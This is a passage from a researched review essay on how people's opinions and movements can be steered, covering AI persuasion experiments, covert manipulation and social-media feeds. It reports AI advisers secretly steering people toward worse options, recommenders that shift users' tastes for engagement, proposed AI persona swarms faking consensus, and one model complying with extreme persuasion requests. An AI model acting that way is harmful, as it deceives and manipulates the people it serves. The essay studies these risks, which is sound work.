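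This is the source of the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective, and a revised version of the paper puts the ratio above three. But the ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 10.8 pence with a margin of error of about 4 pence either way. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also easy to agree to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that larger or repeated donations may be harder to obtain.

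### Limiting the AI to human speed

In the first of the 2026 studies, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and keep its messages about as short. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

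The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the average effect very closely, and each doubling added about the same amount. The increase from 12 to 37 claims, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, an AI would need about 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points, and few people would read them all.

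Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the length and speed of the AI's replies, not the number of facts, although the experiment is often summarised as showing that AI wins by using more facts and loses its advantage when limited to a human number of them. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6 per conversation. The restricted AI still made more than twice as many claims as the debaters it tied with, so it should have won if facts were all that mattered.

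Either the debaters used their facts better or they had some other strength, such as sounding like a person. Length and speed may also help the AI in ways unrelated to facts, such as making it seem knowledgeable. When the researchers restricted the AI, people rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell more than their ratings of enjoyment. So information probably explains much of the AI's advantage, but a clean test would have to vary the number of facts while keeping message length the same.

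### Whether newer models persuade better

Forum readers have cited the 2026 results as evidence that models have stopped becoming more persuasive, or have even become less persuasive since GPT-4o. The results give this some support. The AI's average effect was 13.9 points across the first two studies but 12.9 across all three, which suggests that the models in the third did slightly worse. Most of the conversations in the first two studies took place around November 2025, before the release of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and most of those in the third took place around April 2026.

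But that also means the older and newer models mostly talked to different people at different times. Hackenburg and colleagues report no meaningful difference between the studies and say that Opus 4.6 most consistently performed best. They also gave every model much the same instructions to provide information, which may suit some models better than others. Their results give no evidence of rapid progress over those months, but can't show that progress has stopped.

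The 2025 experiments made a fairer comparison because several models argued with participants from the same pool over the same period. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than the older version (8.6) and two models that were probably much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1). Persuasiveness therefore doesn't simply rise with a model's size or general ability. A company could release a more capable model that is less persuasive, and later make it more persuasive without making it larger.

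### How long the effect lasts

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In September 2026, the researchers did the same with people from the debater and canvasser experiments, most of whom had taken part five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had faded substantially too. When the researchers offered people another £1 bonus, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

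If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months. The actual figure was about 15%, so most of the change may disappear quickly while a small part persists. (The two follow-ups involved different people and models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Some beliefs seem to change more permanently. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Perhaps someone who learns that the evidence for a theory is wrong has less reason to return to their old view than someone who has heard a good case for a higher pension age. How long the change lasts may also depend on the type of argument. In another experiment with conversational AI, several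 kinds of argument still had an effect after a week, but only stories did after seven weeks.

A planner could hold further conversations to keep an opinion from drifting back. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect, only maintain it, or make people impatient. The falling compliance in the quiz experiment is a reason to doubt that ten conversations would have ten times the effect of one. None of these experiments included the added pressure from what appear to be many people, which a social media feed can supply.

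### Agents told to manipulate

The AI argued openly for a position in the policy experiments, but Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied AI advisers with a hidden aim in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money, such as what to buy, and about emotional matters, such as how to resolve a conflict. Each person consulted one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help the person. A manipulative agent secretly tried to steer them toward an option that was not the best for them. The third had the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics to choose from as the conversation developed.

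In the financial decisions, the odds that someone rated the secretly favoured option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral one, and 8.0 times as high with the agent that had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, the odds were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these figures do not mean that people were five to eight times as likely to be misled. If 20% of people would have preferred the worse option after talking to the neutral agent, multiplying the odds by 5.2 would raise that to about 57%, while 2% would rise to about 10%. The neutral agent was also trying to be useful, so part of the gap may come from the good it did rather than the harm the others did.

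The psychological tactics did not clearly help. Together with the poor results for moral reframing and deep canvassing, this suggests that a manipulator needs a hidden goal and a fluent model more than expertise in psychology. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary, because the decisions were hypothetical and participants had little at stake. We can't tell from the experiment whether someone spending their own savings would check the adviser's claims, or would trust the adviser more because the decision is frightening.

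### How AI companies test for manipulation

Testing whether a model can change people's minds requires human participants, but testing whether it will try does not. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade someone on the most extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. These results don't show how persuasive the models are, and a model that refuses may still be highly persuasive.

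Leading companies also publish frameworks that say which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. They have treated persuasion quite differently:

- OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on four levels. A model would reach the highest if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to the out-of-character acts in the first section's table. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, and said it would handle the risk through its rules for users and by investigating misuse.
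- Anthropic, the company behind Claude, left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its policy because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.
- Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which it released two months later, had not reached this level.

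The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. The code covers attempts to influence large populations or individual people who make high-stakes decisions, such as the head of an AI company in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*.

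Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues provide the kind of evidence these rules call for, but they can also help someone build a more persuasive model. The AI Security Institute has withheld most of the 2026 transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could train such a model on transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed a person's mind.

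The thresholds are also hard to compare with experimental results, because the companies define them in words. Google's definition gives no minimum size or duration for a substantial change. A shift of 12.9 points straight after a conversation might qualify, while the 1.9 points remaining months later might not. Neither figure comes from a decision in which the participants had much to lose.

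## Changing opinions through feeds and apparent majorities

A chatbot has to argue for an opinion, whereas a social media feed can influence people just by choosing what they see next. When someone opens an app, a ranking system takes a large pool of posts and predicts how that person would respond to each, based on what they have liked, answered or lingered over before. It combines the predictions into a score:

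score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(reply) + w₃ × p(share) + …

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, and the person's reactions become data for the next round of predictions.

A feed is therefore closed-loop, but it isn't necessarily a planned stimulus sequence. If the system scores each post only by the reaction to that post, it doesn't account for how the post affects the person's later reactions. A company can instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. The system may then show a post mainly because of how it changes the person's later responses.

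### When it pays to change what people want

Suppose someone watches gardening clips for three minutes each. They watch the first political rant for one minute, but each rant makes them watch the next one a minute longer, up to six minutes. A system that looks one clip ahead always shows gardening, and gets 30 minutes of viewing from ten clips. A system that plans all ten shows only rants and gets 45 minutes. If it planned only four clips, it would choose gardening, because four gardening clips get 12 minutes of viewing and four rants get 10. So the further ahead the system plans, the more it can gain by changing the person's tastes instead of satisfying them.

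In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a system with this incentive. They represented a user's tastes and each item of content as directions, u and x, and defined engagement as uᵀx, which is high when the directions match and negative when they are opposed. Users chose items by a version of the earlier choice formula, and their tastes drifted toward what they expected the feed to offer. Users with particular tastes also chose more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them.

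The researchers compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-run engagement. They also trained a version whose score included how well the items suited both the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed.

| How the simulation valued the items users chose | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
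| By the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the tastes the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users to different tastes. The users' eventual choices had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, but less.

The simulation involved no real people, so it doesn't show how far a real feed could change anyone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule for how tastes change from an economic theory, started all the users with similar tastes, and deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change them. But that incentive exists wherever a system can alter tastes and some tastes are more profitable than others. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram,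 have worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, but that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Large changes to Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People given the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

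Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, but again their attitudes did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a person's politics further down the feed, which cut such posts from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization, which means disliking the other party's supporters more than one's own. None changed measurably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.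 People partly counteracted the change, since they were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

These results rule out large effects from changing one person's feed for a few months, but not larger effects from social media as a whole. Cunningham (2023), an economist, points out that the participants' friends and families kept their ordinary feeds and that Facebook had already reduced partisan content before the experiments began. His rough guess is that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of about 1.1 in American affective polarization over four decades.

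Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of that rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, it grew most among the people least likely to be online, and many other countries with social media have seen no similar increase.

### Two experiments on X

Researchers have since found political effects on X, formerly Twitter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran their experiment without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model. The model flagged posts that contained at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence.

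After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension altered them for a week. It moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added flagged posts from other participants' feeds for others. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. Of all participants, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University gives the effect in the version *Science* published in 2025 as 2 points in either direction. The researchers compare this with about three years of growth in American polarization, which is only about 0.7 degrees a year. The estimates are imprecise, and seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly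 have warmed feelings by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

Unlike the Facebook mood experiment, this one asked people how they felt. While scrolling, people shown more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer reported about 5 points less. Sadness rose and fell in the same way, by about 4 points. The researchers could no longer detect these differences in the survey after the experiment.

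Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The share of people with an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

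The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. After people switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A user who later switched the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had followed, so the posts it showed them early on can affect what they see later.

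This explanation is tentative. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The experiment also does not show that anyone at X set out to make users more conservative. Activists may write a disproportionate share of the posts that attract replies, in which case the change in opinion was a side effect of ranking.

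### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments can't explain the difference, because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week and the Meta researchers found none after a much longer period.

How the researchers changed the feeds probably mattered more. Only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw concerned politics. People in Nyhan and colleagues' treatment group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, and perhaps three or four of the missing posts were political. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who saw more politics, and moved 22 hostile posts a day further down the feed for the median participant in the reduction group. They also sorted posts by content rather than by author, which changes the tone of a feed more directly.

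The Meta researchers only reduced or removed things from feeds that had already influenced people for years. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off an algorithm can leave its earlier effects in place, so the Meta results don't show what happens when someone first encounters an algorithm. But removing something doesn't always have less effect than adding it. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts had about as much effect as adding them.

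The choice of questions also affects the results. Someone can become more critical of aid to Ukraine without changing parties, and Gauthier and colleagues found changes only on the more specific questions. But Nyhan and colleagues found no effect on issue positions either, so the choice of questions explains only part of the difference between the studies.

The X experiments were also much smaller. They would probably not have detected an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and small experiments that do detect an effect tend to overestimate it. Even taken at face value, the effects on attitudes in the X experiments were only around a tenth of a standard deviation.

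### Asch's lines

A feed can show how many other people seem to hold an opinion, as well as the arguments for it. People conform for two main reasons. They may treat other people's answers as evidence, or they may want to avoid standing out. Treating agreement as evidence is sensible if the others have made up their minds independently. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and five strangers each have a 60% chance of being right. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is:

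0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%

If one person secretly controls all five, their agreement is worth no more than one stranger's answer, and the chance falls back to 60%.

The American psychologist Solomon Asch tested conformity with a question that people could easily answer alone. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he reported on 123 male students who each joined a group and had to say which of three lines matched another in length. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn.

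The students agreed with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, whereas people judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter never agreed with it. Conformity fell sharply when students could write their answers privately, which suggests that many had not changed their minds about the lines. In other versions, three opponents produced nearly as much conformity as larger groups, and a single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the effect.

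Repeats of the experiment have had mixed results. Perrin and Spencer repeated it with British science and engineering students in *The Asch Effect* (1980), and only one of 396 answers followed the majority. But Bond and Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries in *Culture and Conformity* (1996) and found that the effect was real, though it had weakened in the United States since the 1950s.

Franzen and Mader's *The Power of Social Influence* (2023) is a more recent replication, with 210 people in Switzerland. Participants followed the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, and paying them for correct answers reduced this only to 25%. On political statements, they went along with the group 38% of the time. People therefore conform in their opinions as well as in their judgements about lines, at least while the group is present.

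### Groups of machines that agree

People respond less consistently to machines than to other people. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues replaced Asch's assistants with three small humanoid robots. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right when alone but 75% with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

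Adults can conform to robots when there is no obviously right answer. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues had 30 people play a word-association game with three robots. Participants who could see the robots' choices changed their answers to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could not. Many stopped conforming after the robots made a bad choice, much as the quiz takers in the previous section became less willing to follow a chatbot that had misled them.

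In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several that agreed with one another. The researchers kept the content of the conversation the same and varied only how many agents appeared to be speaking. People who talked with several agents felt more pressure and moved further toward the agents' position. This is the most direct evidence that splitting one program into several voices can add to its influence. However, the participants knew they were talking to machines, and the experiment did not test whether the extra influence would last.

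A planner may be able to influence people without conversation, by making a comment look more popular than it is. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news website, randomly giving some a single false favourable vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. A false unfavourable vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone came to believe what the comments said.

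### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that someone could use AI swarms to produce false majorities on a much larger scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

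One operator might run thousands of such personas. Some would join a gardening forum and others a parents' group, talk about ordinary things for months, and then start expressing the same political opinion. Someone who saw that opinion in several unconnected places might think people had reached it independently. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". An operator could also make an opinion look disreputable by having unpleasant personas support it, as the clown-attacks essay suggests, but none of the experiments above tested that.

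Much of the warning is a forecast, and the evidence so far is narrower. Schroeder and colleagues describe their account of the harms as "conditional claims". Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that they "foresee" coordinated swarms.

| | What people have observed | What the paper forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts | Russian staff ran false Twitter accounts in 2016. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout | AI personas that infiltrate communities and imitate agreement across political divides |
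| Elections | Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or images, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Swarms that discourage selected groups from voting, or spread doubt about courts and election officials |
| AI training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network repeats articles on hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect them | Chatbots that absorb the false stories and repeat them to the public |
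| Adapting to people | Language models have changed beliefs in experiments | Swarms that run millions of small tests and spread whatever works |

Individual AI personas have already fooled people outside the laboratory. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some were written as if by a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. Users found out only when the researchers told the forum's moderators, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. Because the accounts worked separately, the episode doesn't show whether a group of AI personas can create a convincing majority.

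The millions of tests in the forecast would also need very large audiences to detect small differences between posts. An operator would need about 40,000 readers for each of two posts to detect reliably that one leads 51% of readers to agree and the other 50%. The operator would also have to know what those readers believed, but a social media account mostly shows likes and replies. A swarm could therefore become good at attracting attention well before it became good at changing opinions.

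Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be a coincidence. Platforms then don't have to judge whether each post is true, but a real protest movement can also produce thousands of similar posts in an afternoon, and a swarm can learn to copy the timing of those posts. Platforms also have a financial reason to ignore false accounts, which add to the activity they report to advertisers. If people conclude that any crowd online might be fake, they may stop trusting apparent majorities altogether. This form of counter-control would make swarms less useful, but people would also ignore majorities that are real.

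## Directing physical movement

The top rung of Bill Jackson's ladder concerns the body, whereas feeds and false majorities act on what people think and say. Planners can already influence where people walk, how fast they go and when they set off. Some methods act on reflexes or balance, and others only suggest a movement. In general, stimuli that act more directly on the body depend less on the person's agreement but can produce fewer movements.

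A sudden loud bang makes almost everyone blink and hunch their shoulders involuntarily, although the reaction weakens if the bangs continue. Sight also affects balance automatically. Lee and Aronson (1974), in *Visual proprioceptive control of standing in human infants*, stood toddlers in a small room whose walls could slide while the floor stayed still. When the walls moved, the toddlers often swayed, staggered or fell in the same direction. Adults usually sway only a little. A planner can trigger these movements without the person's consent, but can't use them to make someone open a door.

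### Bending a walker's path

Redirected walking relies on the same trust in sight. A virtual reality headset covers the eyes, tracks the head and shows a scene that shifts as the wearer moves. If the software turns the scene slightly with every step, the wearer corrects their course without noticing. They think they are walking straight but follow a curve across the real floor. Designers use this to fit a large virtual world into a small real room, and describe the distortion with three numbers:

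translation gain = virtual distance / real distance

rotation gain = virtual turn / real turn

curvature gain = 1 / radius of the real path

*Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques* (Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues, 2010) measured how large each distortion could be before people noticed. For curvature, 12 people walked along a virtual pavement and then said whether their real path had bent left or right. The researchers set the detection threshold at the curvature where people were correct 75% of the time, halfway between chance and a perfect score. This was an arc with a radius of about 22 metres. A person who walks 5 metres along that arc turns about 13 degrees.

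The other thresholds also allowed large mismatches between real and virtual movement. During a virtual turn of 90 degrees, people could physically turn anywhere from about 72 to 134 degrees. Five metres of real walking could look like anything from 4.3 to 6.3 metres.

People sometimes notice these distortions. If they guess whenever they don't detect a bend, 75% correct answers mean that they detect it half the time. But the participants knew about the manipulation and were concentrating on finding it. Steinicke and colleagues report that people busy with another task tolerate much stronger distortions. In one of their earlier studies, walkers noticed a curve with a radius of about 3.3 metres but did not find it overly distracting.

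A person could walk straight ahead forever in the virtual world while walking in a circle with a 22-metre radius in the real one. The University of Hamburg's *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* puts the space required at about 45 by 45 metres. Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, found a smaller threshold radius of 11.6 or 6.4 metres, depending on how they estimated it. Those circles would be about 23 or 13 metres across, still too big for a living room. The researchers also cite a study in which a common steering method brought little benefit in spaces smaller than 6 by 6 metres.

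Thresholds also vary between people. In figures collected by Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola (2025) in *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR*, people with average sensory sensitivity had a threshold radius of about 21 metres, while more sensitive people noticed even gentler curves, with a radius of 27 metres. Timing redirection to a person's blinks can make it up to 50% more effective, according to *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026). But no current method prevents every collision. When the walker gets too close to a wall, the software has to instruct them to stop and turn on the spot, which makes the redirection obvious.

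Redirected walkers still choose their own destinations. Someone heading for a virtual shop reaches it, and the software controls only their path across the real floor.

### Moving players to a chosen spot

Because people in virtual reality depend on the virtual scene, changing it can also move them to a real place they did not choose. In *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy had 64 people play virtual reality games without telling them that the researchers would try to move them. The target was a spot 1.9 metres away, outside the area each player had used in an earlier round. The researchers moved 56 players there without their noticing by manipulating the virtual environment. Thirteen realised how far they had gone only when they bumped into a real wall.

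The choice of game made a large difference. In the four games that gave players a reason to stay near the middle of the virtual space, 51 of 54 players reached the target without noticing the manipulation. In the fifth game, which gave no such reason, only 5 of 10 did. Of the two players who noticed, one went along with it and the other, who felt uneasy about moving around in a headset, stayed put. So the method worked mainly by making each small step useful for something the player already wanted to do.

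This experiment comes closest to imposed movement, because the players had agreed to play but not to go to that spot. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) reports design workshops on how attackers might exploit such techniques. Researchers can use workshops to identify possible harms, but not to measure how often an attack would succeed.

People without a headset are harder to fool. In *Reality Distortion Room* (2025), Kim, Wilson and colleagues projected moving grids onto the walls and furniture of a living room so that the room seemed to stretch, bend, slide, rise or grow. They encouraged 20 people to walk around and look, without telling them that the study was about movement. People tended to move away from the centre of the room when it seemed to grow, and returned when it seemed to shrink back. When the walls seemed to slide, people drifted along one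 axis of the room.

The projections were obvious, and people probably moved to get a better view. Attempts to make people walk in circles failed in pilot tests and left some participants dizzy and confused. Adding floating specks of light, which gave people something interesting to look at, increased the distance they walked in a minute from 16.7 to 28.8 metres but did not affect where they walked.

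### Walking to a beat

Music can influence pace, which depends on two things:

speed = steps per minute × length of each step

Someone taking 110 steps a minute, each 0.7 metres long, walks at about 4.6 kilometres an hour. If faster music raised their step rate by 3% without changing their step length, they would speed up by only 0.14 kilometres an hour.

Runners may follow small changes in music tempo without being told to. In *Spontaneous Entrainment of Running Cadence to Music Tempo*, Van Dyck, Moens and colleagues (2015) matched music to the step rate of 16 recreational runners. They then shifted the tempo by up to 3% in either direction, and the runners' step rate tended to shift with it. For a runner taking 170 steps a minute, 3% is about five steps a minute.

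Music can also change the length of a step. In *Activating and Relaxing Music Entrains the Speed of Beat Synchronized Walking*, people walked to 52 pieces, all at 130 beats a minute. They kept to the beat in 88.7% of trials, yet walked faster to some pieces than to others, so they must have taken longer steps. In *Spontaneous Velocity Effect of Musical Expression on Self-Paced Walking*, Buhmann, Desmet and colleagues (2016) asked people only to walk at a comfortable pace. Some music made them walk faster than they did in silence, and some made them walk slower. Three measurable features of the sound explained 56% of the variation, so a planner could use them as a rough guide for choosing songs.

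The influence is weaker on a city street. In *Tempo and walking speed with music in the urban context*, 38 participants did not match their steps to the beat of any song they heard. Practice seems to help people who want to follow the music. *Music Tempo* describes overweight adults who walked to music with a preset beat over nine months. They learned to match the beat and, after training, could keep the pace without the music.

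### A car that plans around the driver

Most self-driving cars predict what other drivers will do and try to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that also considers how other drivers will react to it. Their program treats the driver as someone who picks the best response to whatever the car does:

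driver's response = the action that maximises R_driver, given the car's plan

car's plan = the plan that maximises R_car, given the driver's response

R_driver scores how much the driver likes an outcome. It is a weighted sum of features such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding a crash, with the weights learned from examples of driving. The designers choose R_car, the car's own score. Like the adversaries trained on a response model, the planner selects its next move using a prediction of what the person will do.

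Suppose a self-driving car is about to merge in front of a human driver. If the driver loses 2 points by braking and 100 by crashing, the program predicts that the driver will brake, so the car merges. If the program assumed that the driver would keep the same speed, the car would wait. The car learned to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that the driver would go first. The designers did not program these tactics. People who drove against the car in a simulator tended to respond as intended.

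The method works because most drivers want to avoid a crash, and it becomes dangerous if the driver is looking at a phone or likes to test whether the car will give way. Sadigh and colleagues therefore also worked on ways for the car to learn a driver's style by testing how the driver reacts to its movements. In any case, a driver can do little besides brake, speed up, change lane or go first.

One car can influence many drivers at once. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Stern, Cui and colleagues had about 20 people drive around a circular track, where small changes in speed grew into waves of stopping and starting. A computer-controlled car smoothed out these waves by keeping a steadier speed. The people behind it braked less because the traffic ahead was steadier, whether or not they knew why.

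### Following a robot through smoke

A robot can also influence people who have little time to think. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it made an obvious mistake on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit they had not used before. All 26, including those who had seen the robot make a mistake, followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in.

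The researchers also tested small groups with robots that performed worse. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two of the six participants went in, two waited beside the robot until someone fetched them, and two left by the way they had come.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have suspected that the fire was staged, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. The robot's directions to the unfamiliar exit also seemed reasonable, since a building's emergency guide might know a safer route. The study is good evidence that people may overlook a machine's earlier mistakes when it offers help in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that they would follow it into visible danger.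 Mistakes during the emergency itself did put some people off.

### Prompts on a phone

A phone can choose when to suggest a walk. Researchers test such suggestions with a micro-randomised trial, in which a program repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt. They compare the steps the same people take after a prompt and after no prompt, rather than comparing people who have an app with people who don't. The trial can therefore show when prompts work and whether they become less effective over time, though the result is still an average effect.

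HeartSteps is an app that encourages short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, which lasted 42 days and included 37 adults. The app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion at five user-chosen times a day, making up to 210 decisions per person. It tailored suggestions to the user's circumstances and sent none to people who were already walking.

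Klasnja, Smith and colleagues reported the results in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019). People normally took about 253 steps in the half hour after a decision. A suggestion of any kind added 35 steps on average, or about 20 seconds of walking, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. Suggestions to go for a walk added 59 steps on average, more than suggestions to stand up or stretch. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual number, but the effect shrank as the weeks passed.

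The later analysis in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* left out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app. A year-long successor, HeartSteps II, also prompted people to break up long periods of sitting. Even volunteers who have agreed to wear a sensor every day can be hard to observe for a whole year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from only ten of its participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key measurements were missing.

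Reinforcement learning can choose prompts that suit each person. In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (2017), Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues used it to select text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. Those who received the selected messages became more active and walked faster, while those who got a weekly reminder did not. But the trial had only 27 participants, and the selected messages also arrived more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the learning.

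The learning algorithm also has to account for annoyance, because a prompt that gets someone to walk now may make them more likely to ignore later ones. The algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) tracks how many prompts a person has recently received and estimates how much sending another would reduce the effect of later prompts.

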